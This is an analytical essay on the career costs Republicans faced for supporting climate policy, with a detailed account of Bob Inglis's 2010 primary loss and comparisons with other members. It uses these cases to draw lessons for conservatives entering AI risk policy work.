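# Career costs for Republicans who championed climate action, and the lesson for AI risk policy

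## Party primaries, climate policy and the kinds of career cost

Climate policy offers a long American record of what conservatives risk by working on a cause that the Republican Party associates with its opponents. The best-known case is Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who proposed a carbon tax and in 2010 lost his party's nomination by 71 to 29 percent. Republicans have treated his defeat as a warning ever since. Conservatives now face the same worry when they consider a career in AI risk policy, the government and think-tank work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Most of them will never run for office, so how much they can learn from his defeat depends on how the penalty works, starting with how American parties choose their candidates.

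### Primaries, runoffs and safe seats

A primary is the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election in November. States set the rules, including whether only voters registered with the party can take part (a closed primary) or all voters can (an open primary). In most states the candidate with the most votes wins, but some, mainly in the South, require a majority and hold a runoff between the top two candidates if nobody gets one. USAFacts' *Runoff election definition* lists nine states that set runoff dates for their 2026 congressional primaries, including South Carolina, where the runoff comes two weeks after the first vote.

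Runoffs hurt unpopular incumbents because the vote against them is no longer split. They also produce lopsided results. In Houston this year, two sitting Democrats, Christian Menefee and Al Green, won 46.0 and 44.2 percent in the first round, and Menefee then won the runoff by 69.3 to 30.7 (Ballotpedia, 2026).

Most seats in the House of Representatives are now safe, meaning that the district is so one-sided that the same party can expect to win it in every general election. Morris (2026), in *This year's U.S. House elections will be least competitive on record*, counted the districts that either party would have a reasonable chance of winning if the national vote were tied. The number fell from 101 in 1976 to 33 out of 435 under the 2026 maps. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

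An invented district shows why a member in such a seat fears the primary more. In November, 300,000 people vote there, 180,000 of them for the Republican, while 60,000 vote in the Republican primary. Suppose a stand on climate wins the member 10,000 independents but angers much of the party's base. The independents only add to a margin that was already 60,000 votes. In the primary, 30,001 angry voters, about a tenth of the November electorate, are enough to end the member's career.

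Legislators do seem to reason this way. In *Rejecting Compromise*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong asked state legislators and city officials about proposals that would move policy part of the way toward what they themselves wanted. Between 13 and 23 percent rejected such offers. Those who expected voters to punish a compromise rejected them more often, and they mostly had primary voters in mind. In experiments on a representative sample of the public, most voters rewarded compromise, including most primary voters. But primary voters of the legislator's own party who disliked the particular deal did punish it, and they made up roughly a third of the legislator's primary electorate. A third cannot win a two-way race alone, but it can supply a challenger with activists and a line of attack. These experiments dealt with half-measures toward a legislator's own goal, so taking up the other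 party's cause could well anger more people.

Incumbents rarely lose primaries. By Ballotpedia's count, 11 House members had lost primaries by August 18 this year, four of them Republicans. That is under 3 percent of the chamber, though the number is high for the past decade. NPR's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) compares Senators Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who both voted in 2021 to convict Donald Trump on impeachment charges. Murkowski won reelection in 2022, after Alaska had moved to a single primary ballot that sends the top four candidates of any party to November. Cassidy came third this May with about 25 percent, after Louisiana had barred registered Democrats from the Republican primary. Two senators are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the size of the penalty depends on who may vote as well as on what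 the politician did.

### Carbon taxes and cap-and-trade

The two policies at issue in 2010 were ways to put a price on carbon dioxide, the main gas that human activity adds to the atmosphere. A carbon tax is a charge on each ton emitted. The government usually collects it from fuel suppliers or power plants, which then pass it on to customers through higher prices. The tax is revenue-neutral if the government returns all the money through cuts in other taxes or payments to households.

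A typical car emits about 4.6 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. With a tax of $25 a ton, its owner would pay $115 a year, or around 22 cents per gallon of gasoline. The Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Comparison of Two Climate Change Mitigation Approaches* (2021) cites an estimate that such a tax would raise about $100 billion a year. Split equally among 340 million Americans, the revenue would be about $290 each. A couple with two cars would pay $230 on their driving and receive $580. They would gain overall unless the tax on everything else they use, from heating to groceries, exceeded $350, which would take another 14 tons of emissions.

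In models that the same research service reviewed in *Attaching a Price to Greenhouse Gas Emissions with a Carbon Tax*, using carbon tax revenue to cut existing taxes helps the economy more than equal payments do, but poorer households fare worse.

Under cap-and-trade, the government sets a legal limit on total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare permits to companies that cannot. A cap therefore fixes the amount of emissions and leaves the price uncertain, whereas a tax does the reverse. Both make coal, oil and gas more expensive, and the difference hardly mattered in elections. In their 2010 campaign platform, House Republicans promised to fight any "national 'cap and trade' energy tax", according to PolitiFact's *Promises about Environment on GOP Pledge-O-Meter*.

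### The party's shift between 2007 and 2010

Three years earlier, several prominent Republicans had expected the issue to help them. In January 2007, the Los Angeles Times' *Climate is changing, politically* reported that the Republican pollster Whit Ayres was calling global warming a winning issue among Republicans as well as Democrats. That November, *Generational test for Republicans* (VandeHei and Harris, 2007) reported the same view from Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, and Ken Mehlman, a former strategist for George W. Bush whom a client was by then also paying to promote a market-based climate policy. In the same article, Inglis, who had recently come to accept the science, said Republicans would "get hammered" if they did not deal with the issue soon. Ayres had just polled the 49 most competitive House districts for Environmental Defense, a group that campaigned for emission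 limits, and found that independents there were much more likely to support a candidate who voted to cut emissions.

All of that applied to general elections in swing districts. Republican voters in the same poll were surprisingly supportive of action on warming, but they were much less likely to hold a member to account for doing nothing, and 26 percent of them said that global warming did not exist. Judging by the poll, a Republican in a safe seat had very little to gain from supporting climate action and might offend a quarter of the party's voters.

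Republican concern about global warming was falling. *Global Warming Falls Still Farther on Republicans' Policy Agenda* (Doherty 2008) reported that the share of Republicans who called it a top priority fell from 23 percent in January 2007 to 12 percent a year later. The Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) reported that the share who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 62 percent in 2007 to 49 percent in 2008 and 35 percent in October 2009. Between 2008 and 2009, the share fell most among moderate Republicans, from 69 percent to 41 percent.

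Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a history of the climate fight and later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, gave PolitiFact the usual explanation: the recession made costly policies hard to defend, Republicans resisted Barack Obama's main initiatives, and the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that arose in 2009, put pressure on moderates. This fits the later part of the drop in Pew's figures better than the earlier part, because nearly half of the drop had happened by April 2008, when Bush was still president and the financial crisis was months away.

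Republican politicians turned against climate policy later than the party's voters did, but they turned quickly. *Republican Party Stances on the Issue of Climate Change* quotes the party's 2008 platform, which still called for "measured and reasonable steps" on emissions. John McCain, the party's nominee that year, campaigned for cap-and-trade. In June 2009 the House passed a Democratic cap-and-trade bill, known as Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, with the help of a few Republican votes. That summer the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body, went on record against it, The Washington Times (2009) reported. By then Governor Tim Pawlenty of Minnesota, who had promoted a regional cap-and-trade plan in 2007, was calling the Democratic plan "overly bureaucratic, misguided" in a letter to Washington. *Pawlenty changes course on cap-and-trade* (Richert, 2009) connected the change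 with his apparent plans to run for president. By March 2010 McCain also opposed climate legislation and called the science "inexact", according to Carbon Brief. Waxman–Markey died in the Senate that year.

In Pew's October 2009 survey, only 14 percent of Americans had heard a lot about cap-and-trade, and that group opposed emission limits by 64 to 32 percent. Conservative Republicans were the most likely to have heard a lot, at 28 percent. Among moderate and liberal Republicans, 51 percent still favored limits even if energy prices rose as a result. The pressure on Republican politicians therefore came from an attentive minority, much like the third of primary voters in the compromise experiments.

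The November 2010 elections hardened the new position. According to Gizmodo, Bloomberg reporter Anthony Adragna later interviewed former members of Congress and several dozen former senior aides, and most said that reluctance to support climate action in public had grown since then. Tea Party-backed candidates had helped Republicans win the House that year partly by attacking vulnerable Democrats over cap-and-trade, so Republicans were learning from Democrats' defeats as well as from the few in their own party. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, compared House members' scores on climate votes from 2007 to 2021 and found that members who break with their party, once common on both sides, have become extremely rare.

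### Four costs and who bears them

"Career cost" covers several losses that are easily confused. Losing a seat is the most visible, and it can happen only to elected members. The defeat has a known date and a published margin, and reporters cover it, which is probably why Inglis dominates discussion of the subject.

A second career cost is losing a staff job or an appointment, or never getting one. Members of Congress can dismiss their aides at will, and the president can do the same with political appointees. A think-tank researcher can lose a post or a promotion, and a student can fail to get a first internship. These losses seldom become public, because an office need not explain why it turned down an applicant, and personnel officials don't announce which names they strike from a list. Nobody knows how often a Republican aide has lost a job over a climate position, and the lack of public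 cases is weak evidence either way. When a member loses a primary, however, the whole staff is certain to need new jobs.

Losing donors hurts members of Congress, who must pay for campaigns, and think tanks and student groups, which depend on grants. It also hurts aides and researchers when their employers run short of money or become cautious. Conservative groups applied some of this pressure in advance by asking candidates to sign pledges, and the party applied some too. Late in 2009 members of the Republican National Committee circulated a list of ten positions, at least eight of which a candidate would have had to share to get party funding. The third was "opposing cap and trade legislation". ABC News' *Ten Key Republican Party Public Policy Positions for the 2010 Election Cycle* prints the list, which nobody formally introduced after the committee's chairman, Michael Steele, made his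 opposition clear. In January 2010 the committee passed a looser resolution, which urged party leaders to deny money to candidates who clearly did not support the core principles of the 2008 platform, as The Washington Times (2010) reported. That was an odd standard on climate, since the 2008 platform had called for action. Supporters of renewable energy can also use money to apply pressure. This August Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee lost his primary after a renewable-energy super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, spent $2 million opposing him and supporting his challenger.

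The last career cost is losing one's place in the party, along with its invitations, committee posts, endorsements and recommendations from colleagues. In November 2009 the Charleston County Republicans censured Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, partly for working with the Democrat John Kerry on a cap-and-trade bill. *US Sen. Lindsey Graham Censured by SC County GOP* (Smith 2009) quotes the county chairwoman calling the issue "the straw that broke the camel's back". Lexington County followed about two months later, by 13 votes to 7, at a meeting that some members had already left, according to CBS News' *S.C. County GOP Censures Lindsey Graham*. Climate was not the only reason, since both resolutions also cited the bank bailout and Lexington's added immigration. Graham stayed in the Senate. A senator with years left in a term can ignore a county committee more easily than a 25-year-old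 who hopes for a reference from one of its members.

Politicians can also avoid all four costs by changing their minds in time, as Pawlenty did. Gingrich appeared in a 2008 television ad with the Democratic speaker Nancy Pelosi, calling for action on climate change. The Center for Public Integrity recorded that while running for president in 2011, he called the appearance the "dumbest single thing" he had done in recent years. Counting defeats leaves out such reversals, as well as everyone who saw the risk and kept quiet from the start.

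### What an aide can learn from a member's defeat

Most jobs in AI risk policy are ones that voters never see. Aides to members of Congress and to committees draft bills and prepare hearings. Officials at agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, may design the tests or negotiate access to the models. Think-tank staff write proposals and brief policymakers who might adopt them. Students enter the field through internships and fellowships, and people move between these jobs as administrations and congressional majorities change.

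The second and fourth costs matter most for all of them, and one employer or a small professional circle imposes both. That can make life easier than it was for Inglis, because one sympathetic boss can protect them, but it can also make it harder, because one hostile official can do the damage and an aide has no voters to appeal to. Anderson and colleagues found that state legislators who imagined negotiating in a private meeting were readier to compromise than those who imagined a public one, which suggests that being seen is part of what deters compromise. An aide's memo stays in the office, but a think-tank report permanently carries its author's name, so its author's visibility is closer to the member's than to the aide's.

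A defeated member has also lost the only job of its kind in the district, while an aide can apply to another office. A student risks less on any one day, but choosing what to train for over the next several years is harder to reverse than a vote.

The two cases connect through hiring. A member who fears a primary will not hire someone to work on the dangerous subject, or will hire them and assign something else. That fear, even if exaggerated, can close off jobs for people primary voters have never heard of.

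## How Bob Inglis lost his seat in 2010

For his first six years in Congress, Inglis dismissed climate change as nonsense. He knew only that Al Gore, then the vice president, wanted to do something about it, and "that was the end of the inquiry", he recalled in Carnegie Council's *Free-Enterprise Solutions to Climate Change, with Bob Inglis* (2017). He represented Greenville and Spartanburg, in the churchgoing northwest of South Carolina, and his record suited the district. The Christian Coalition scored him at 100 percent, the National Rifle Association gave him an A, and he voted to impeach Bill Clinton. He had promised to serve only three terms, so he gave up the seat in 1998 and ran for the Senate. He lost and went back to practicing real estate law.

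### Three steps to a carbon tax

Inglis says he changed his mind about climate change in three steps. In 2004, when he was running for his old seat, his eldest child, Robert, had just turned 18. Robert told Inglis he would vote for him, but that Inglis had to clean up his act on the environment. Inglis's wife and four daughters agreed. Then, after returning to the House, Inglis went to Antarctica with the Science Committee and watched researchers drill ice cores, which preserve a record of the ancient atmosphere. The cores showed carbon dioxide rising with the Industrial Revolution. Finally, on a trip to the Great Barrier Reef, in 2008 according to Euronews, he snorkeled with the Australian scientist Scott Heron and learned that warming water was killing the coral. Inglis, a committed Christian, felt that Heron was worshiping God by showing him the reef, and came home wanting to be like him.

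Inglis had already accepted the science by November 2007, before that last trip, so seeing the reef seems to have given him a reason to write a bill.

Inglis introduced the Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act on May 13, 2009. It would have taxed coal, oil and natural gas produced in the United States or imported. The tax would have started at $15 a ton in 2010 and risen each year, adjusted for inflation, up to $100 in 2040, according to LegiScan's *Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act of 2009* (2009). The bill would have cut Social Security payroll taxes by as much as the new tax brought in. Raising the carbon tax beyond what was needed to pay for that cut would have required a two-thirds vote in Congress. Mother Jones' *Confessions of a Tea Party Casualty* explained that a border adjustment would have taxed certain imports and exempted exports, so that American factories would not lose business to China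 and India.

At $15 a ton, the owner of a typical car would have paid about $69 a year, or 13 cents per gallon. A worker earning $40,000 was then paying 6.2 percent, or $2,480, in Social Security tax, and a cut of less than 0.2 percentage points would have covered the extra cost of driving. Retirees, who vote in primaries, were harder to satisfy because they also drive and heat their homes, but most of them have no payroll tax to cut.

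Inglis had two cosponsors, the Illinois Democrat Daniel Lipinski and the Arizona Republican and future senator Jeff Flake. Their fact sheet, *The Triple Win*, appealed to skeptics of climate science by presenting the bill as a tax cut and a way to depend less on foreign oil. Two other carbon tax bills were before the House that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market-Based Greenhouse Gas Control* (2009), but the cap-and-trade bill had already cleared its committee. Inglis's bill died without a hearing. When Mother Jones asked whether Republican leaders had shown any interest, he shook his head and blamed "the t-word".

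In June he voted against Waxman–Markey, the cap-and-trade bill, because he thought it was hopelessly complicated and expected it to give Asian manufacturers an advantage on energy costs. He was with his party on the climate vote that Republicans cared about most that year. But opponents could still attack him for proposing a tax of his own and for saying that humans were warming the planet.

### Two primaries, two years apart

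Inglis had already won one primary in which his views on the environment were an issue. The Christian Science Monitor later reported that Charles Jeter, his only challenger in June 2008, thought Inglis was vulnerable because he was relatively moderate on environmental policy and Iraq. In early 2007 Inglis had voted for a Democratic resolution against the "surge", President Bush's plan to send more troops to Iraq. Inglis beat Jeter by two to one.

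That October, during the financial crisis, he voted for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank bailout. By early June 2009 five Republicans were running against him, according to Roll Call's *Inglis Faces Deluge of Primary Challengers in South Carolina 4* (2009). The fifth was David Thomas, a state senator. Wallbank's *'Conservative' Issue For South Carolina's Inglis* (2009) reported that Thomas launched his campaign by saying he was disappointed in two of Inglis's votes, against the surge and for the bailout. Inglis had introduced his carbon tax bill less than four weeks earlier.

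By August four challengers remained, and Inglis still looked safe. He had sided with his party on 96 percent of that year's party-line votes and had supported President Obama's position less often than Eric Cantor, the second-ranking House Republican, had. Chip Felkel, a Republican strategist in Greenville, told Wallbank that 20 to 25 percent of voters in any district will vote for anybody but the incumbent, and that he doubted there was enough discontent to unseat Inglis. But Inglis had raised only $130,000 in six months, very little for an incumbent, and Trey Gowdy, the elected prosecutor in Spartanburg, had raised $88,000.

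At a town hall meeting that summer, Inglis told constituents to turn off the television when Glenn Beck, a Fox News host, came on, because Beck was "preying on fear". The crowd shouted him down, and opponents set up a website with the motto "We choose to keep Glenn Beck and replace Bob!" In September Joe Wilson, another South Carolina Republican, shouted "You lie!" at Obama during a speech to Congress. Inglis called on Wilson to apologize and was one of seven House Republicans who voted to reprimand him. During the campaign, Inglis also met with donors who had given thousands of dollars to his earlier races but were now holding back. They told him that Obama was a Marxist who planned to wreck the economy and make himself dictator, and they did not give Inglis any money.

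The official returns are in the Federal Election Commission's *2010 U.S. House of Representatives Results* and its *2008 U.S. House of Representatives Results*.

| Republican votes, 4th District | June 2008 primary | June 8, 2010, first round | June 22, 2010, runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Inglis | 37,571 (67.0%) | 23,877 (27.5%) | 22,590 (29.3%) |
| Trey Gowdy | – | 34,103 (39.2%) | 54,412 (70.7%) |
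| Other candidates | 18,545 (33.0%) | 28,968 (33.3%) | – |
| Total | 56,116 | 86,948 | 77,002 |

Inglis effectively lost his seat in the first round of the primary, when nearly three-quarters of Republican voters chose someone else. Roll Call's *Inglis Limps Into Runoff With Gowdy in South Carolina* (2010) reported that Gowdy beat him by more than 40 points in Spartanburg County and stayed competitive in Greenville, Inglis's home county. Gowdy's 39 percent would have won the nomination that night in most states, but South Carolina requires a majority, so the race went to a runoff, which he won 71 to 29.

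The other three challengers' supporters could vote again on June 22 or stay home. If turnout had held steady and everyone else had voted for the same candidate again, Inglis's small rise in vote share would have amounted to about 1,600 extra votes. That is less than 6 percent of the 28,968 votes those three challengers had received, and he needed 68 percent of them to win.

But turnout fell by 9,946, or 11 percent, and Inglis received 1,287 fewer votes than in the first round. The share of the eliminated candidates' voters he won over depends on who stayed home. If every candidate's supporters dropped out at the same rate, it is still about 6 percent. If, much more generously, everyone who stayed home was a discouraged Inglis supporter, he won over 8,659 of the eliminated candidates' voters, or about 30 percent, and Gowdy took the other 70 percent. These estimates leave out people who voted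 only in the runoff and people who switched between the two finalists, because neither group can be counted. Still, the results strongly suggest that a large majority of Republicans wanted Inglis gone and cared much less about who replaced him.

The vote against Inglis more than tripled, from 18,545 in 2008 to 63,071 in 2010. Many of those voters were new, since turnout was 55 percent higher. A contested primary for governor on the same ballot presumably brought some of them out. Rasmussen Reports' *Election 2010* (2010) found on election night that 39 percent of the state's Republican primary voters affiliated with the Tea Party, a movement that hadn't existed two years earlier. Inglis faced a larger and angrier electorate, but he had also lost a good part of his old support, since his own vote fell by more than a third.

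### What the reports from election week blamed

Reporters who covered the runoff mostly blamed Inglis's vote for the bailout. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go*, published the day before the runoff, called it his "biggest sin" and listed climate among several lesser ones. The Washington Times described the vote as a key issue in the race. Fox News reported that his challengers had painted him as a liberal for it, and also mentioned his remark about Beck, but not climate. The Washington Examiner's *S.C. conservatives put Rep. Inglis out of work* (2010) said the bailout vote had probably doomed him, although it misdated the vote by a year and placed it after the Joe Wilson affair.

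Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* attributed Gowdy's win to his portrayal of Inglis as a Washington insider who had drifted from his conservative values. It said Inglis's work on environmental legislation had "occasionally angered conservatives", but did not name that work as the cause of his defeat.

A second defeat on the same day supports the bailout explanation. Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina congressman who had voted for TARP, lost the runoff for governor to Nikki Haley by 65 to 35 percent. He had not sponsored a carbon tax, yet he lost nearly as badly as Inglis did. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis* celebrated the two defeats together.

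Joe Wilson's 2010 primary is evidence against the idea that the bailout vote cost Inglis his seat. All of South Carolina's House members, including Wilson, voted for the bailout, according to the Washington Examiner. Wilson still won his primary with 83 percent of the vote, against the same man he had beaten with 85 percent in 2008, before the bailout. His opponent was weak, and Wilson had shouted at Obama in the meantime, which presumably made voters much more forgiving. Even so, South Carolina Republicans were evidently willing to overlook the bailout vote in a congressman they otherwise liked.

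The surge vote is also hard to blame for Inglis's loss, because Walter Jones of neighboring North Carolina opposed the wars in both Iraq and Afghanistan and kept his seat. Jones faced a contentious primary over the wars in 2008, but two years later he won with 77 percent against two challengers. Inglis himself had beaten Jeter after the surge vote. Even Jones said in Roll Call's *The Inglis Patient's Diagnosis* (2010) that the bailout could be Inglis's Achilles' heel. The carbon tax bill has a counterexample too, since Flake co-sponsored it and later won a Senate seat.

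None of these men closely matches Inglis, but together their cases suggest that a Republican could get away with any one of his offenses. Inglis had committed all of them and had also supported immigration reform.

The quarrels over Beck, Wilson and Obama may well explain why Inglis did so badly, but not why he drew so many challengers, because Gowdy and the others were already running. An unnamed Republican quoted by Roll Call between the two rounds pointed to these episodes. They also hurt his fundraising, since the reluctant donors were, Inglis said, "all Glenn Beck watchers".

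Inglis kept offending people almost until the last day. Shortly before the runoff, about a dozen Tea Party activists told him that a number on the back of every Social Security card identifies the bank that bought the cardholder at birth. He tried to look clueless, which he thought was better than arguing. Voters repeatedly pressed him to call Obama a socialist, but he instead said that the president wanted a very large government that spent too much. He told Mother Jones that he could see their disappointment but believed that using the word would break the commandment against false witness.

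The mood against incumbents certainly hurt Inglis, but by itself it doesn't explain why he in particular lost, or why he lost by 41 points. Nearly every incumbent survived it, and he was only the third House member to lose a primary that year. One of the two who lost before him, Parker Griffith of Alabama, had recently switched parties, which gave voters an obvious reason to question his loyalty.

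Inglis's campaign is easier to fault. Gowdy nearly matched him in fundraising, which challengers seldom manage. Inglis did not attack Gowdy early, when doing so might have kept him from becoming established. He attacked Gowdy late in the first round for wavering on earmarks (money that members of Congress direct to local projects), then dropped the attack for the runoff. In his last advertisement, Inglis told voters that he had "made mistakes", while Gowdy used his to promise a willingness to fight. A harsher campaign might have narrowed the gap, but it seems unlikely to have won Inglis the two-thirds of the eliminated candidates' voters he needed.

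### Inglis's own verdict

Inglis has given more than one explanation of his defeat. Between the two rounds, he told Roll Call that some voters were confused and that his opponents were distracting them with side issues such as abolishing the Federal Reserve. In August 2010, he said he had lost because he would not go along with conspiracy theories about Obama, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In an interview with Mother Jones that summer, he discussed climate mainly as an example of how talk radio was frightening the party away from sensible policy.

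By November, Inglis was convinced that his position on climate had done him the most damage. Lehman (2010), in *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*, interviewed him as he prepared to leave his congressional office. After discussing the surge and the bailout, Inglis said that the "most enduring heresy" had been saying that climate change was real. He said his constituents thought he had gone over to "Satan's side". Heused the phrase about heresy again in a 2012 interview for the PBS program Frontline, published in *Bob Inglis* (Breslow, 2012), and was still using it in 2017.

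He had some grounds for thinking so. WHYY's *Climate change candor* recounts a campaign event where two or three hundred Republicans gathered under a tent in Spartanburg County. A Christian radio host asked Inglis for a yes or no on whether humans were causing climate change. He said yes, and the crowd booed him so loudly that he felt "blasted out from underneath the tent". Some constituents thought it an affront to God to suppose that people could alter His creation. No account of the race describes a comparable scene about the bailout. But a politician remembers being booed, and Inglis would have had no such memory of voters who quietly decided in October 2008 to vote him out over the bailout.

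Each explanation of Inglis's defeat can help the people who offer it. Inglis has been trying since 2012 to persuade conservatives to accept a carbon tax, and the story that he sacrificed his seat to the cause gives him a standing that a story about bank bailouts would not. That can't be the whole reason for his view, since he stated it in 2010, before he had founded any organization. Opponents of climate policy had their own motive for agreeing with him, because activists who can claim one congressman's defeat will find it easier to frighten the next. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From Frontline, A Look at the Skeptics’ Advance*, an interviewer suggests to Myron Ebell, a leading critic of climate policy, that he is smiling because his side won one. "Of course we won one!" Ebell replies. The American Spectator wanted Republicans to fear voting for bailouts, and it told the story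 to suit that aim.

Inglis came closest to reconciling the accounts in his interview with Carnegie Council, where he said that in the depths of the recession it looked as if he had crossed to the other team and was marching with Al Gore. On this reading, climate was the most vivid evidence for the charge that Gowdy was making anyway. A Republican president had asked for the bank bailout, but climate action was a Democratic cause. The reading fits Gowdy's message and how little Inglis's voting record mattered. It also fits the timing, because the local party was cooling toward him before the carbon tax bill existed. In early 2009 he showed Greenville County's Republican executive committee a slide suggesting that the average voter was only slightly right of center, and he urged them to keep right without driving off the road. The next speaker declared himself a 10 on Inglis's ten-point scale,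 and the crowd cheered wildly.

### Why one race cannot separate the causes

The size of the defeat makes it harder to attribute to a single issue. Gowdy won the runoff by 31,822 votes, so Inglis would have needed 15,912 of Gowdy's voters, or 29 percent, to switch. For either climate or the bailout alone to have decided the race, that many people must have voted for Gowdy because of that issue and been willing to overlook their other objections to Inglis.

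Probably neither the bailout nor the carbon tax alone explains Inglis's defeat, because the same people tended to be angry about several things. Suppose a voter disliked both, and either would have been enough to make her vote for Gowdy. Both issues mattered to her, but removing just one would not have changed her vote. If enough voters were like her, neither can be singled out as the issue that cost Inglis the seat.

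The 2008 primary helps a little in narrowing down the causes of Inglis's defeat. He had already voted against the surge and drawn complaints about his environmental views, yet he still won 67 percent, so most of the damage came from something later. But almost every other possible cause came later: the bailout, the recession, Obama's presidency, the Tea Party, the carbon tax bill, the fights over Beck and Wilson, and a challenger with money. These all arrived within about a year and a half in one district, and the election returns don't show why people voted as they did.

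On balance, the evidence suggests that Inglis drew serious opponents mainly because of his support for the bailout. Thomas complained about it, reporters heard about it, and Barrett, who had also supported it, lost too. Inglis's position on climate very likely widened the margin of his defeat and added to the bitterness. But a Republican with an otherwise identical record who had kept quiet about climate would still have been in serious trouble in that district in 2010.

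### After the defeat

Gowdy won the general election in November with 63 percent of the vote. Inglis had won with 60 percent two years earlier, so replacing him did not weaken the party's hold on the seat. In a competitive district, Republicans might have protected their incumbent for fear of losing the seat to a Democrat.

Inglis's staff gathered at a Mexican restaurant in Greenville County on the night of the runoff, already expecting to lose. Inglis had no definite plans that summer. He mentioned looking for work in sustainable energy, at a university or at a think tank, and was starting to consider lobbying. These were better options than most people have after losing a job, but he could not easily recover his place in the party. He told Euronews in 2018 that a candidate who loses a general election can go home to the party, but one who loses a primary has been "kicked out of the nest"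 and has "no home to go to". The profile described him as a virtual exile in his home state. He has since become well known for the work he took up in 2012 and has won a Profile in Courage Award, but much of the praise has come from outside his party.

Some later accounts also overstate the margin of Inglis's defeat. Euronews gives the result as 71 to 21 percent, and Ebell remembered it as 79 to 21.

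## What happened to other Republicans who backed climate action

Few House members lose primaries for any reason. Brookings' *Congressional Elections* (2026) counts 397 who sought reelection in 2010, the year Inglis lost. Four lost primaries, and only two of those were Republicans. They were Inglis and Parker Griffith of Alabama, who had switched parties. Another 54 lost in November, almost all of them Democrats.

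| Election | Sought reelection | Lost a primary | Share | Lost in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 397 | 4 | 1.0% | 54 |
| 2012 | 391 | 13 | 3.3% | 27 |
| 2014 | 392 | 5 | 1.3% | 13 |
| 2016 | 392 | 5 | 1.3% | 8 |
| 2018 | 376 | 4 | 1.1% | 30 |
| 2020 | 394 | 8 | 2.0% | 13 |
| 2022 | 383 | 14 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 2024 | 387 | 4 | 1.0% | 11 |
| Total | 3,112 | 57 | 1.8% | 165 |

Nearly half of these primary defeats came in 2012 and 2022, the first elections after a census, when states redraw their districts. As Sabato's Crystal Ball explains, new maps can put two members of the same party in one district, and one of them has to lose. In the other six elections, the primary defeat rate was 1.3 percent.

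None of the four Republicans who lost primaries this year seems to have lost for supporting climate action. According to Ballotpedia, Trump endorsed nobody in Dan Crenshaw's primary in Texas and backed Thomas Massie's challenger in Kentucky. The House Ethics Committee was investigating Cory Mills of Florida. The renewable-energy super PAC opposed the fourth, Andy Ogles.

These rates are averages, and most members do nothing to anger their own party, so Republicans who supported a carbon tax or cap-and-trade may have run a much higher risk.

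### Thirteen Republicans who took the risk

In June 2009, eight House Republicans voted for Waxman–Markey, the cap-and-trade bill that Inglis opposed. The bill passed 219 to 212 and would have failed without them. They make the best comparison with Inglis because most of them faced angry primary voters in the same year he did. Grist (2009) reported that within a week of the vote, conservative pundits were calling them the "Elite Eight". A poster that circulated online arranged their "mug shots" around an upside-down elephant, according to Inside Climate News' *Thriving Political Careers for GOP’s Turncoat “Cap and Tax 8”*.

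The table adds Jeff Flake, who cosponsored Inglis's carbon tax bill, and four Republicans who took up the issue later.

| Member | Position | Next election | Result | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Bono Mack, California | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 House primary | Won with 71% | Little-known opponent |
| Mike Castle, Delaware | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 Senate primary | Lost, 47% to 53% | Moderate on guns and abortion; voted for the bank bailout |
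| Mark Kirk, Illinois | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 Senate primary | Won, then won the seat | Promised to oppose cap-and-trade as a senator |
| Leonard Lance, New Jersey | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 House primary | Won with 56% | Moderate suburban district |
| Frank LoBiondo, New Jersey | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 House primary | Won with 75% | Long-serving member in a moderate district |
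| John McHugh, New York | Voted for Waxman–Markey | None | Became Secretary of the Army | Obama had chosen him before the vote |
| Dave Reichert, Washington | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 House primary | Advanced, then won in November | All parties share one primary ballot |
| Chris Smith, New Jersey | Voted for Waxman–Markey | 2010 House primary | Won by two to one | In Congress since 1981; leading opponent of abortion |
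| Jeff Flake, Arizona | Cosponsored Inglis's carbon tax | 2010 House and 2012 Senate primaries | Won both | Known for fighting federal spending |
| Carlos Curbelo, Florida | Introduced a carbon tax | 2018 general election | Lost by under 2 points | Democratic-leaning district in a Democratic year |
| Francis Rooney, Florida | Voted against denouncing a carbon tax | 2018 general election | Won | Safe Republican seat |
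| Brian Fitzpatrick, Pennsylvania | Voted against denouncing a carbon tax | 2018 general election | Won | Moderate record on many issues |
| John Curtis, Utah | Founded the Conservative Climate Caucus | 2022 House and 2024 Senate primaries | Won both | Several opponents in 2024 |

Only Castle lost a primary. Five of the eight ran for the House again in 2010, and all five won their primaries. That is enough to rule out a near-automatic penalty for the vote, but five cases are too few to rule out a large one. If the vote had raised each member's risk of losing from 1 percent to 10 percent, the chance that all five would win anyway would be 59 percent (0.9^5). Even if each had faced a 30 percent risk, all five would have won about one time in six.

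Their margins are better evidence. Conservative challengers directly attacked these members over cap-and-trade, but the attacks mostly failed. Lance had the closest race, and he would have won even if all the votes for his three Tea Party opponents had gone to one of them. Inglis, who had voted against the bill, got 27.5 percent in the first round of his primary.

The districts probably explain much of the difference. Obama had carried most of the eight in 2008, and none was in the South. Reichert's district, east of Seattle, was home to Microsoft and was becoming more Democratic. According to Inside Climate News, in a recording leaked in the summer of 2010, he told local party officials that he had cast some pro-environment votes only to keep environmental candidates from running against him. For a member like him, voting against the bill may well have been riskier than voting for it.

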